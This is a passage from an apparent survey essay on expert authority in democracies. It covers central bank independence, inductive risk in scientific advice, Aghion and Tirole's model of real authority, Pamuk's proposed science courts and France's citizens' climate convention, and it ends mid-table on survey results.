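The last condition concerns motive. Politicians want to be re-elected, while Tucker expects technocrats to care about their professional and public reputation for doing the job. That helps only if the job is clear. A legislature that gives an agency conflicting goals has not settled the political choice between them. In the words of a review of Tucker's *Unelected Power* (2018) in The American Interest, it "merely relocates" the problem.

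The Bank of England's power over interest rates meets these conditions. The Treasury's inflation target is a number, so anyone can check whether the Bank has met it, and hardly anyone campaigns for high inflation. Governments have the commitment problem that Kydland and Prescott described. Economists understand interest rates fairly well, and many outside the Bank criticise its decisions. Parliamentary committees question its officials, whose reputations depend largely on inflation. The Bank meets the condition about distribution least clearly, because a rise in rates helps savers and hurts people with mortgages. But the effects spread across the whole economy, and the Bank does not choose which group should gain.

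A central bank's independence can be easier to justify for some of its powers than for others. Money and Banking judges that newer tools, such as buying large quantities of bonds, are less well understood than interest rates and may have larger effects on who gets what. In 2017 the economist Larry Summers made a broader objection to Tucker, arguing that inflation was now too low for the fear of politicians creating too much of it to justify independence. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because low interest rates anger savers, who tend to vote, and because nobody would have trusted politicians to stop in time. Summers's premise that inflation was too low held only until high inflation returned in 2021 and 2022.

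Blinder's tax authority would address a real commitment problem, since a government that promises low taxes on new factories is tempted to raise them once firms have built the factories. It still fails, because the details of a tax code decide who pays, and voters disagree at every election about who should. Tucker names tax and social security as fields that fail for this reason. Blinder could answer that Congress would set the distributional goals first. But if those goals were loose, the authority would still be deciding who gains and who loses, and to make them precise enough to prevent this, Congress would have to write much of the tax code itself. The version in which Congress votes on the whole package avoids this difficulty, but then Congress makes the decision and the authority becomes something like Mill's drafting commission.

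Some existing agencies also fail to meet Tucker's conditions. In The Regulatory Review, he criticises the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 to protect borrowers and other customers of financial firms. He thinks its single director had too much power and its objectives were too vague, whatever the value of its mission. Tucker distinguishes agencies that could meet his conditions after reform from those that never could. A legislature can replace a single director with a committee and rewrite an objective, but it cannot remove distributional choices from tax policy.

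Tucker's tests rule out some of the fields in which politicians' promises are least reliable, which is a drawback for supporters of delegation. Climate policy, for example, has unusually late benefits, so the case for commitment is strong. Christensen and colleagues report that some environmentalists would leave climate decisions to panels of scientists because politicians are short-sighted. But Tucker would keep environmental policy with politicians because the public is too divided about its aims.

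### Can the legislature take the power back?

Blinder defends the Federal Reserve against the objection that delegation is undemocratic with the argument given above for the Bank of England, that an elected legislature granted the power and can take it back. He writes, "Delegated authority must be retrievable." He compares Congress to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. Elected politicians also choose the Federal Reserve's goals and appoint its governors.

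Tucker also argues from the separation of powers that an independent central bank protects the elected legislature's control over taxation. Surprise inflation works like a tax, because it reduces the real value of what the government owes. The US government's debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so by Barro and Gordon's estimate one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to it. A president who controlled the money supply could raise that sum without asking Congress.

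These are good replies, but the first conflicts with the argument about promises. A government that cannot be trusted to keep inflation at 2% may be no more trustworthy when it promises to leave the central bank alone. McCallum argues in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence* that the commitment problem applies to the government and the central bank together, so an agreement between them does not remove it. Piga describes a version of this argument by the economist Henrik Jensen, in which the government waits until people have formed their expectations and then renegotiates the arrangement.

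In the example above, people expect 2.5% inflation with Rogoff's banker in charge. A government that suddenly took the power back would choose 3.5%, reducing its loss from 6.25 to 3.75. The delegation is therefore safe from this temptation only if taking the power back carries a penalty that adds more than 2.5 to the government's loss. If there is no penalty, the banker is in effect an adviser. So revocation must be difficult for the commitment argument to work, but still possible for the democratic reply to hold.

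Countries strike this balance differently. In Britain an ordinary Act of Parliament is enough to take the power back, and a government with a majority can usually pass one. In the United States, Tucker notes, laws are hard to pass and then hard to repeal. Congress can in principle end the Federal Reserve's independence, but a majority of voters might want this for years without getting it. In the euro area, taking the power back would require the unanimous treaty change described earlier. In Social Europe in 2018, the economist Dani Rodrik accepted that electorates sometimes do better by limiting their own future choices, and asked whether this was true of Italy. Because Italy uses the euro, it cannot choose its own inflation target or devalue its currency. It agreed to this when it joined, but its parliament cannot take these powers back while the country keeps the euro.

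Revoking a power can also be politically difficult even where it is legally easy. If a government introduced a bill to take control of interest rates, workers and lenders would expect higher inflation as soon as they thought the bill might pass. Wages and borrowing costs would rise before the government had gained anything. This helps protect a good central bank from a reckless government, but it would also discourage a sensible government from taking power back from a bad central bank. A legislature's failure to revoke a power is therefore poor evidence that it still approves of the arrangement.

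It is also unclear whether legislatures grant this power for the public's benefit. Dziuda and Pflueger (2025) point out that the conventional account leaves open whether politicians who care only about re-election have any reason to create an independent central bank. Tucker suggests that a left-wing party gains by handing control of inflation to a central bank if its opponents expect it to handle inflation badly, while a right-wing party may prefer to leave its rival with the problem. This would explain why a Labour government made the Bank of England independent. He thinks independence lasts only if it has general benefits, such as lower interest rates when lenders no longer fear inflation.

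The conflict between commitment and revocation is limited because, in the model, a government gains only by surprise. If it has to take the power back openly, by a law that comes into force after people have had time to renegotiate their wages, it gains no extra output. Holders of long-term government bonds would still lose, so notice does not protect everyone. But commitment mostly requires delay and publicity, and an ordinary statute can provide both. The need for commitment does not by itself justify making a delegation almost impossible to reverse, as the euro area has done. Supporters of that arrangement need a further reason, such as the fear that one member state would use the central bank at the expense of the others.

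## The case that advice cannot be kept apart from decision

People who want experts to advise and people who want them to decide both assume that a government can separate the two jobs. Critics make two arguments against this assumption. Philosophers of science argue that scientists cannot report a finding without first making a value judgement that ought to be the minister's. Economists who study organisations argue that an official who knows much less than an adviser will usually approve whatever the adviser proposes. The first argument would apply even if the minister understood the whole report, and the second even if the report contained no value judgements.

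### How much evidence is enough

The philosophers criticize the *value-free ideal*, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a finding. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, explains that its defenders still allow values to guide which problems a society has scientists study and what it does with the results. They also allow scientists to prefer theories that are precise or predict well.

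Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, which is central to science, requires a moral judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is a moral question. People want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had been, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was confident enough.

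An example with numbers shows how this risk of error, known as inductive risk, can affect a decision. Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* of 0.10 that a chemical is harmful. Banning a harmless chemical costs 10, in whatever units the government likes, and allowing a harmful one costs *L*. Getting it right costs nothing. A ban then has the lower expected cost if

p × L > (1 − p) × 10, which is the same as p > 10 / (10 + L)

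| Cost of missed harm (L) | Probability needed for a ban | Expected cost of a ban | Expected cost of no ban | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 9 | 5 | No ban |
| 200 | 0.05 | 9 | 20 | Ban |

The evidence is the same in both rows. Only the view of how bad the harm would be has changed. (Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, derives a more general threshold that also counts the benefits of being right.)

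Suppose instead that the scientists tell the minister only whether the chemical is harmful, without mentioning the 0.10. If they call a chemical harmful only when they are 95% sure, they will report that the evidence does not establish harm. A minister who puts the cost of missed harm at 200 will then probably leave the chemical on sale, even though the minister's own values favor a ban. The scientists have in effect made the decision, perhaps without noticing, because the 95% standard may just be a convention in their field.

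### Can advisers report the odds and stop there?

The obvious reply is that the scientists should have reported the probability of 0.10. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave accepting or rejecting them to whoever has to act, because one finding can have many uses and no single standard of proof suits them all. This works in the example, where both ministers hear the same number, apply their own values and reach opposite decisions.

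Rudner anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.10, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.10, and accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. This argument is weak on its own, because a scientist can be 10% confident of something without accepting that 10% is the correct figure. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue more persuasively that someone has to decide how many possible sources of error to consider before stating a probability, and how precisely to state it. More caution produces a vaguer answer, and no formula gives the right balance between caution and precision. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the critics' objections to Rudner's original argument but thinks his conclusion still holds for advisers, for practical reasons to do with how they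 have to communicate.

The German philosopher Gregor Betz offered a different defence. He argued that scientists can state their uncertainty openly and weaken each claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, which leaves hardly any risk of error to make a value judgement about. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which attaches words such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability.

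Hedging reduces the problem, but it can make the advice useless. Scientists may be practically certain that the chemical's probability of harm lies between 1% and 30%. That does not help a minister whose threshold is 5%, or one whose threshold is 17%. Carrier makes a similar point about climate policy. Governments have to choose a mix of cutting emissions, adapting to warming and engineering projects such as planting trees, and he does not see how anyone could work out the right mix from claims that are practically certain.

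Hedging also does not settle what counts as evidence. The philosopher Stephen John, whom Carrier cites, pointed out that the climate panel's preference for peer-reviewed work excludes important data that no reputable journal has published yet. A stricter rule keeps out more bad data but also more good data, so the panel has to weigh one kind of error against the other before it can state its uncertainty. Douglas (2021) objects in *The Rightful Place of Science* that a rule of speaking only when nearly certain treats false alarms as the only errors that matter, even though reporting a real danger too late is also an error.

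Carrier's own solution is to let advisers rely on values as long as they state them. An adviser can say "if you would rather overestimate side effects than underestimate them, do this" without endorsing that preference. Better still, advisers can prepare several complete policies, each based on different values, and let elected politicians choose. In an epidemic, one policy might put public health first, another the economy and a third individual liberty.

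His best example is a dispute between the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern over how much to spend on preventing climate change. Economists usually give future costs less weight than present ones, and the discount rate is the annual rate at which that weight falls. Nordhaus used 6% and found that large spending now would not pay, while Stern used 1.4% and found that it would. At 6%, a million dollars of damage a century from now counts for about $2,900 today, and at 1.4% about $249,000. Nordhaus had taken his rate from market interest rates, as though it were a fact, while Stern argued that the choice of rate was a moral one about how to treat future generations. Nordhaus then made the rate an adjustable setting in his model and labelled one of the options "Stern-discounting".

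This is good evidence for Carrier's view. Critics found a hidden value judgement, and the modeller made it an explicit parameter that anyone could change. But the judgement concerned only one number, in a model that other economists had strong reasons to scrutinise.

### Judgements made earlier in the research

The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000) and extended it to choices that scientists make long before they write a report. She drew on research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. Her doctoral dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), had already found problems of interpretation in the human population studies, animal experiments and biochemistry.

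In some studies, researchers gave dioxin to rats and examined slides of their livers for signs of cancer. Some slides were ambiguous, and counting them as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than counting them as healthy. Douglas thinks the researcher should consider which mistake would do more damage. The minister receives the result as a single figure, which doesn't show that any slides were ambiguous.

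In *Science-Based Policymaking*, Kurtulmuş describes ways that scientists' advice can shape a decision apart from how they state their uncertainty. If a government wants to close any factory whose emissions damage public health, its scientists might leave mental illness out of their definition of health, or report only chemicals that harm more than 0.1% of the population. Either choice could keep a factory open.

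In her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas argued that values should have only an "indirect role" in what scientists conclude. Values can help scientists decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but they are never evidence themselves. For example, scientists should not think a chemical is safe because it would be very profitable.

A practical difficulty with her position is that moderately cautious estimates from different experts can combine into an overly cautious one. Kurtulmuş describes a coastal city whose citizens want to be moderately cautious about flooding. Climate scientists put the probability of a damaging rise in sea level at 15% but report 18% to be cautious. Economists put the damage at $125 million but report $150 million for the same reason. The city multiplies the two reported figures and gets an expected loss of $27 million, 44% more than the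 $18.75 million implied by the central estimates. Each group was as cautious as the citizens wanted, but the combined estimate was more cautious than they wanted.

Kurtulmuş concludes that the advisory body that combines the research should manage the values in it. The example also supports a view closer to the value-free ideal, because if both groups had reported their central estimates and ranges, the city could have added its caution once, at the end.

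Given the replies, the argument's strongest claim, that scientists *must* make moral judgements, looks too strong. Dressel shows that an ideal scientist could set a standard of proof by its benefits to science alone, and ignore the consequences for everyone else. But Dressel also thinks that in some cases scientists *should* not ignore those consequences. Real advisers, unlike ideal scientists, choose models, definitions and evidence under time pressure, and no minister could review every choice.

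But many of those choices make no difference to the decision. Suppose that counting the doubtful slides as cancerous raises the probability of harm from 0.10 to 0.13, and counting them as healthy lowers it to 0.07. The minister who needs a probability of 0.17 to ban the chemical still allows it, and the minister who needs 0.05 still bans it. How the slides are counted changes the decision only for a minister who rates missed harm at between about 67 and 133. An adviser can work this out and raise the issue only when the decision depends on it.

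This works for judgements that somebody has noticed. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that value judgements in climate models are hidden beneath years of earlier decisions, so nobody can now identify them. Carrier replies that Winsberg has not backed up such a sweeping claim and that analysts have identified many of them, including the discount rate. Both are probably right about some models. Advice on a contested policy will nearly always contain some value judgements that the advisers have missed. This does not mean that the advice contains the decision. Advisers who report probabilities, label their assumptions and test which ones matter can leave most of the choice to the minister.

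### When the official knows less than the adviser

All of those remedies assume a minister who can use the information. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model of what happens when the person in charge may not know enough. They had companies mainly in mind, but they also remark that a country's president really controls only a small share of the decisions that the executive branch makes. Their "real authority" is what this discussion has called effective authority. With an official as the boss and an adviser as the subordinate, the model runs as follows:

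1. There are at least three possible projects, which look identical to begin with. For each person, at least one of them would be very bad.
2. The official and the adviser each try to find out what the projects would do. Each either learns everything or learns nothing, and more effort makes success more likely.
3. The adviser recommends a project if the effort succeeded.
4. The official, who has the legal right to decide, picks a project or does nothing.

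An official who has learned what the projects would do picks the best one and can ignore the adviser. An official who has learned nothing will not pick one at random, because one of the projects is a disaster. But the adviser's favourite benefits the official on average, so the official approves it rather than do nothing.

Suppose the official is informed with probability 0.2 and the adviser with probability 0.8.

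| Who is informed | Probability | Whose choice prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser only | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | The adviser's |
| Both | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | The official's |
| Official only | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | The official's |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | Nobody's (no project) |

The adviser's choice prevails in 64% of cases, although the official has all the legal power. If a new law gave the adviser the power to decide, and both worked as hard as before, the figure would rise to 80%. So who holds the legal power matters only in the 16% of cases where both are informed. It would matter more if the official were better informed. If the official were informed with probability 0.6, the adviser would prevail in 32% of cases, and legal power would matter in 48%.

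The 64% is easy to misread, because an adviser who prevails may want the same project as the official. In a simple version of the model, Aghion and Tirole use one number for the chance that both prefer the same project. If that chance is 90%, only 6.4% of cases end with a project that an informed official would have rejected. If it is 30%, about 45% do. Even then, the official does better by listening to the adviser than by ignoring the advice, so advisers whose aims differ from the government's can keep their influence.

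In the model, informing the official has a drawback, because an adviser who expects the official to learn the facts independently, and perhaps overrule the recommendation, has less reason to investigate. Advisers may also withhold background knowledge that would help the official check their work. With the figures above, an adviser gains by sharing it only if the official's favourite project would give the adviser more than 80% of the benefit of the adviser's own favourite. An adviser's real authority grows when decisions are urgent or the official is overloaded, and a minister in a crisis usually faces both conditions.

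Several of the assumptions make advisers look stronger than they are. Real ministers are seldom completely ignorant, and they can usually ask a second adviser, while the basic model has only one. The result also depends on the official preferring any sensible project to none. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would be worse than doing nothing, an uninformed official can refuse to approve anything until the adviser produces evidence that rules those out. Refusing will not help much in an epidemic, when doing nothing may be the worst choice.

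The model also leaves out how an adviser might steer an official who does read the advice. Kurtulmuş describes how advisers can do this without lying. In one example, a city wants to improve public health and is choosing between parks and bike lanes, which would improve it about equally. Parks would also bring more economic benefits, and bike lanes more environmental ones, but the city knows neither fact. Advisers who favour bike lanes can report the health and environmental benefits and say nothing about the economic ones. Governments can steer the public in the same way by choosing which questions to put to their scientists.

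Kurtulmuş suggests a test of whether the government or its advisers are deciding. The government is in charge if, with the advisers' preferences held fixed, different government preferences would change the policy in a wide range of cases. The minister who hears "0.10" passes this test, because a minister more concerned about missed harm would choose a ban. The minister who hears only that nobody has established any harm may fail it.

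### The paradox of scientific advice

In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that governments expect advice to be both neutral and useful, and that these aims conflict in a way better technique cannot fix. To be useful, an advisory committee has to say which risks are worth worrying about, leave out what does not matter and call some changes "damage", all of which requires a view about what people value. A committee that avoids such judgements protects its reputation for neutrality but tells the government less of what it needs to know.

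Germany's Radiation Protection Commission chose neutrality in 2001, when people worried about the long-term effects of mobile phones. According to Carrier, the commission looked for established evidence of harm and refused to recommend lower radiation limits as a precaution, because it considered the desirable level of protection a political question. This principled position left politicians to decide about precaution without the commission's help.

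In 1976 a soldier died in a small outbreak of swine flu at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The committee that advised the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines first recommended making a vaccine but not giving it to anyone yet. The CDC's director wanted to go further, so he telephoned the members to ask whether they would oppose vaccinating the whole population within three months. None did, and President Gerald Ford accepted the plan. The program had vaccinated 40 million people by the end of the year, at a cost of $135 million. The pandemic never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. Pamuk uses the case to show how conjectural such advice can be. It also fits Aghion and Tirole's model quite well, since the scientists and officials who knew most had settled on a plan before the president, who had the legal authority, approved it.

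Committees can also go wrong by guessing what is politically possible. Pamuk reports that Britain's scientific advisers did not seriously consider a lockdown in early 2020, partly because they believed the public would not accept one. If so, they made a political judgement on ministers' behalf and took an option away from them.

Douglas wants advisers to make the necessary value judgements responsibly, and other philosophers want them to use the public's values instead of their own. Pamuk objects that this works only where the public already agrees. Few people would blame a scientist for stressing the dangers of a pollutant that may be killing people, but with a new technology there may be no settled public view to follow. Adding committee members with different backgrounds helps somewhat, but no small group of experts can represent a country. She concludes that committees cannot solve the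 problem themselves and that citizens need to scrutinise their advice. To allow this, she has proposed a "science court" where experts argue before a jury of citizens.

Pamuk's paradox may be more of a trade-off, and she allows that committees can be more or less neutral. Nordhaus's adjustable discount rate made his model both more neutral and more useful. Pamuk's argument is strongest where advisers have to simplify. A minister with ten minutes cannot read five policy packages, and whoever shortens them has to decide what to leave out.

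Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology in public life, reached a related conclusion in *The Fifth Branch* (1990) by observing the committees of scientists who advise American regulators. In her account, scientists and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins, and the result affects who has power, because outsiders find it harder to challenge a judgement once it counts as science. Even a government that gives risk assessment and risk management to separate bodies must decide which judgements go to which. But this evidence describes how committees behave, and Pamuk points out that it does not establish whether neutrality is still worth aiming for.

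The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thinks advisers can be useful without choosing for the government. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he distinguished four roles. In the example of the chemical, a *pure scientist* publishes research on it and leaves others to find it. A *science arbiter* answers the minister's factual questions, such as how likely the chemical is to cause harm. An *issue advocate* tells the minister to ban it. An *honest broker* sets out a range of choices, such as banning the chemical, requiring a warning label, restricting it to factories or waiting for another study, and explains what each would achieve. Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists present their political preferences as though the science required them.

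The honest broker is a good answer to much of the argument about values, and Carrier's policy packages are a version of it. It also helps with the argument about information, because the official learns what each option would do before choosing. However, the broker still decides which options to list, and a minister cannot choose one, such as the warning label, without hearing of it. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, complains that philosophers have concentrated on inductive risk and neglected the work scientists do in helping to define the problem and propose the options.

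Governments can guard against this by asking more than one broker. John, in work that Kurtulmuş discusses, proposes that ministers consult several committees that openly start from different values, much as a person might take financial advice from a banker and medical advice from a doctor. Kurtulmuş replies that the pieces of advice cannot always be used separately. The city with the flood defences cannot use the economists' damage estimate without the climate scientists' probability. If two committees disagree about that probability, the minister must again judge between experts.

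## The case for putting experts under citizens' scrutiny

Supporters of citizens' scrutiny want experts who disagree to argue in public, where lay people can question them. They care more about whether outsiders can discover and challenge a specialist's assumptions than about whether the specialist advises or decides. A scientific adviser and a central banker can both misjudge the facts, and both make value judgements on other people's behalf.

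One argument for citizens' scrutiny is that experts may know less than they think about how a policy will turn out. The other is that, in a democracy, people should have a say in decisions that affect them, including decisions about research.

### Can experts predict how people will respond?

Most critics of technocracy object that it is undemocratic. The American political theorist Jeffrey Friedman asked in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) whether it even works, meaning whether experts can relieve social and economic problems without causing worse ones. Gunn (2021), in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*, and Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, both set out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

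1. To solve a social problem, a government needs to know how serious the problem is, what causes it, what would reduce it and what the remedy would cost, including any side effects.
2. Policies work by changing what people do, so experts have to predict how people will react to a new law or tax.
3. People react to their situation as they understand it, and their understanding depends on the ideas they have come across.
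4. Those ideas differ from person to person, and often from the expert's own. Friedman calls this "ideational heterogeneity". The differences are not random, so experts cannot count on them to cancel out in a large population.
5. Most social scientists ignore the differences. Economists, for example, tend to assume that people will respond to an incentive as an economist would.
6. Their predictions are therefore likely to go wrong, and their policies to have effects that nobody intended.

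In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment that shows the kind of mistake he had in mind. When day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they were paying for.

Friedman also thought that learning more could make an expert's judgement worse. People tend to notice and believe information that fits what they already think, so the more they learn, the more confirmation they seem to have. He called this the "spiral of conviction". His examples were prominent economists who, in his view, dismissed evidence against their explanations of the 2008 financial crisis.

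He did not claim that prediction is impossible. Schools, mass media and social norms give people many ideas in common, and he wanted social scientists to investigate, case by case, how far a particular population shares them.

In Gunn's summary, Zeynep Pamuk replied by asking for evidence of how much trouble these differences in people's ideas cause. Forecasts also fail because data are missing or unreliable, and Friedman did not show that the differences do comparable damage. Friedman answered that nobody can know in advance how large future mistakes will be, so a theorist can compare types of government only by reasoning about them.

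That answer is a large concession, because if the size of the errors is unknown, the argument cannot show that experts do more harm than good. Politicians have to predict people's behaviour too. Researchers can also measure errors afterwards, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock did with experts' political forecasts, and two economists discovered the effect of the day-care fine by trying it out. Friedman's argument is strongest for policies that a government cannot test on a small scale first.

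It also gives little support to citizens as judges. Friedman thought many voters regard the solutions to social problems as obvious and ask only whether a politician means well, so it doesn't occur to them that a well-meant policy might backfire. He saw a poor choice between fairly open-minded citizens who are unaware of this danger and dogmatic experts who are aware of it.

His own remedy was to let people leave a bad employer or supplier for a better one, and to redistribute enough wealth that poor people could afford to. Moore replies that experts would have to design that system too, and that somebody would have to decide which problems it should cover. Some buildings in Miami have private sea walls, but a wall that protects one property may send water onto the neighbour's. Whether flooding is a private or public problem is then a political question, and owners can't settle it by leaving.

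So Friedman's argument is a reason to check experts' predictions. Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, likewise concludes that social scientists need to be "kept in check, not given more power". The claim that citizens should do the checking needs a separate argument.

### Dewey's answer to Lippmann

The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that modern society is too large and complicated for anyone to know at first hand, so people rely on simplified pictures, which he called stereotypes. He proposed that bureaus of experts gather reliable information for officials but stay separate from the people who made the decisions, which put him closer to the advisory view than to technocracy. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he gave ordinary citizens little role beyond supporting the government when things went well and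 the opposition when they went badly.

John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but rejected the small role for citizens. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he compared government to shoemaking. The shoemaker knows best how to mend a shoe, but the wearer knows best that it pinches and where. Dewey argued that experts who lose touch with citizens no longer know which problems to solve, and that they develop interests of their own. His remedy was better public discussion, in which social scientists and journalists would supply citizens with the facts.

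According to Gunn, Friedman thought Dewey had missed Lippmann's main point, which was that social scientists and journalists also rely on simplified pictures when they choose which facts to pass on. This is a good objection to depending on any one source of facts, but it has less force against a debate between rivals, who each have a motive to bring up what the other left out.

Dewey also offered a way to decide who should have a say. *The Democratic Control of the Scientific Control of Politics* (Brown, 2013) explains that Dewey considered a matter public if it has significant consequences for people not directly involved in it. By this test, much of science is public because governments act on its results. Following Heather Douglas, Brown argues that a democracy should not allow an institution both authority over other people and freedom from their control, although scientists have traditionally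 expected both. The police have authority but must answer to the public, while a private club can run itself because it has no power over outsiders.

Brown would make scientists less independent but keep their authority, because modern policy cannot do without it. Lay people can take part in some research directly. Farmers and people who live downstream may know more than laboratory scientists about how a fertiliser behaves locally, and they can say which risks they mind most. Where the work is too technical or takes too long for that, Brown wants scientists to act as the public's representatives, with the same kinds of duties as legislators or judges. A national academy might authorise them for their social responsibility as well as their competence. This would allow much less public scrutiny than direct participation, since experts would be approving other experts.

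Public control could start even earlier, with the choice of what to study. *The Democratization of Science* describes the standard account, which holds that the public should pay for science and let scientists govern it, because outsiders cannot tell which research will prove useful. Pamuk (2022), in *Politics and expertise*, objects that the choice of research limits the choice of policy later on. Early Covid-19 models focused on the number of deaths and left out delayed treatment for other diseases, domestic violence and the effects of isolation on mental health, so they gave governments no comparable estimates of the harm a lockdown would do.

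Pamuk wants citizens to have more influence over research priorities. She would distribute some of the grant money by lottery so that unconventional projects have a chance. She also defends a democratic right to withdraw public funding from research that could endanger society, such as work on lethal pathogens.

### Pamuk's science court

In the 1960s and 1970s, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a court for scientific disputes. Rival experts would make their cases and cross-examine one another before a panel of scientist-judges, who would rule on the facts and leave value judgments for later. President Ford set up a task force to study the idea. Levie (2024), in *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise*, recounts that Minnesota tried it in 1976, in a dispute over a high-voltage power line across farmland. The farmers rejected the court because they saw it as a way to give power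 to unelected experts.

Pamuk's version, from her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021), keeps the cross-examination but replaces the judges with citizens and has them consider facts and values together. It would work like this:

1. Citizens ask for a hearing on a policy question that involves science and usually has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to keep schools open in an epidemic or return wolves to Yellowstone National Park.
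2. Scientists argue for each side and question one another in public, which should bring out their assumptions and how uncertain they are.
3. A jury of randomly selected citizens discusses the question, considers the evidence in the light of its members' own values, and chooses a side.
4. The jury's verdict goes to the government as a recommendation.

In *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, Pamuk would have citizens sit as jurors because lay people are at a disadvantage when they debate scientists directly. The jury's verdict would not be binding; she told Levie that she was reluctant to take power away from the mass of citizens and give it to a few people chosen at random. The drawback, as Stern (2022) points out, is that legislators could ignore the jury.

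Pamuk's best example of what a science court might add is the American advice on masks. Early in 2020 the leading public health officials all told people that masks did not help, and in April they reversed themselves. Scientists had disagreed about the evidence in the meantime, but the public did not hear them. In Undark's interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she says this made the new advice harder to believe.

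Open disagreement might also persuade people that scientists know nothing. Pamuk accepts the risk, but she thinks people who watch scientists argue will also notice what they agree on. During the pandemic, for instance, they would not have heard scientists on either side call vaccines ineffective. Levie is less confident and worries that a court could lend respectability to extreme views. A format that needs two sides makes this more likely, because it gives both equal time even when nearly all specialists are on one side.

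Cross-examination offers some protection. In 2020 the Stanford professor John Ioannidis and his colleagues tested residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies and concluded that Covid-19 was about as deadly as influenza. Other scientists found serious flaws in the study, but Pamuk reports that Ioannidis had already used it to lobby the Trump administration against lockdowns. In a science court, his critics could have questioned him in front of the people weighing his evidence.

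Pamuk's second proposal, which would be easier to adopt, is for advisory committees to publish minority opinions, as US Supreme Court justices do. A review of the 1976 swine flu programme found that the advisers had been overconfident and had suppressed dissent for the sake of consensus. If they had published a minority opinion, President Ford would have learned of the doubts before he approved the plan.

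There is little evidence on how a science court would perform. Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* describes a University of Minnesota course in which students have argued before juries of local volunteers since 2018, taking both sides of questions such as federal investment in nuclear power. One juror trusted what the students presented because they seemed impartial. Jurors might be less trusting of scientists who had staked their careers on one side.

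### The French climate convention

Citizens' assemblies provide better evidence, because governments have used them for real decisions. President Emmanuel Macron set up France's Citizens' Convention on Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax. Its 150 members were drawn by lot to resemble the population in age, sex, education and region. They had to propose ways, in a spirit of social justice, to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030.

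The members met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. They split into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. They heard and questioned more than a hundred specialists, and lawyers helped them put their ideas into legal language. They produced 149 proposals.

This almost reversed Thomas Christiano's division of labour, in which citizens choose the aims and experts find the means, because the government set the aim and citizens worked on the means. The citizens also did not simply repeat what specialists told them. Many economists favour a higher carbon tax, but the convention did not recommend one.

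Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He rejected three of them almost at once, and his government weakened others. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their proposals.

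Pamuk views the convention more favourably. She told Levie that it had a lot of impact and that its proposals went further than French politics had seemed to allow. She also agreed that politicians need to be held more firmly to such promises, "so it's not window dressing". The flight rule supports both points, since the convention put the idea on the agenda and the government decided how much of it to accept.

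### Do citizens want this?

The American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse doubted that most people want a larger part in politics. For their book *Stealth Democracy* (2002), they ran focus groups and used a 1998 Gallup survey of 1,266 American adults. In the survey, 86% agreed that elected officials should stop talking and take action, and 31% agreed that government would run better if it left decisions to unelected, independent experts. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that people would rather leave politics to decision-makers who have nothing to gain personally, and described people as "surprisingly smitten with the notion of elite experts making choices" (quoted in LSE's *The expert cure*).

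But 31% is a minority, and people may agree with such a statement as a way to complain about politicians. In *Attitudes in established democracies show there is still a place*, Bertsou and Pastorella (2016) attribute support for expert decision-makers to distrust of representative institutions, combined with a belief in democracy as a system.

Eri Bertsou then tested which jobs people would give to experts. In 2017 a polling company showed 7,357 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania two ways of making policy on one of five issues and asked which they preferred. The descriptions randomly varied who designed the policy, who made the final decision and who carried it out, so Bertsou could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a process.

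| Task given to independent experts | Instead of | Effect across all issues (percentage points) | Effect for climate change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy | The national government | +9 | +18 |
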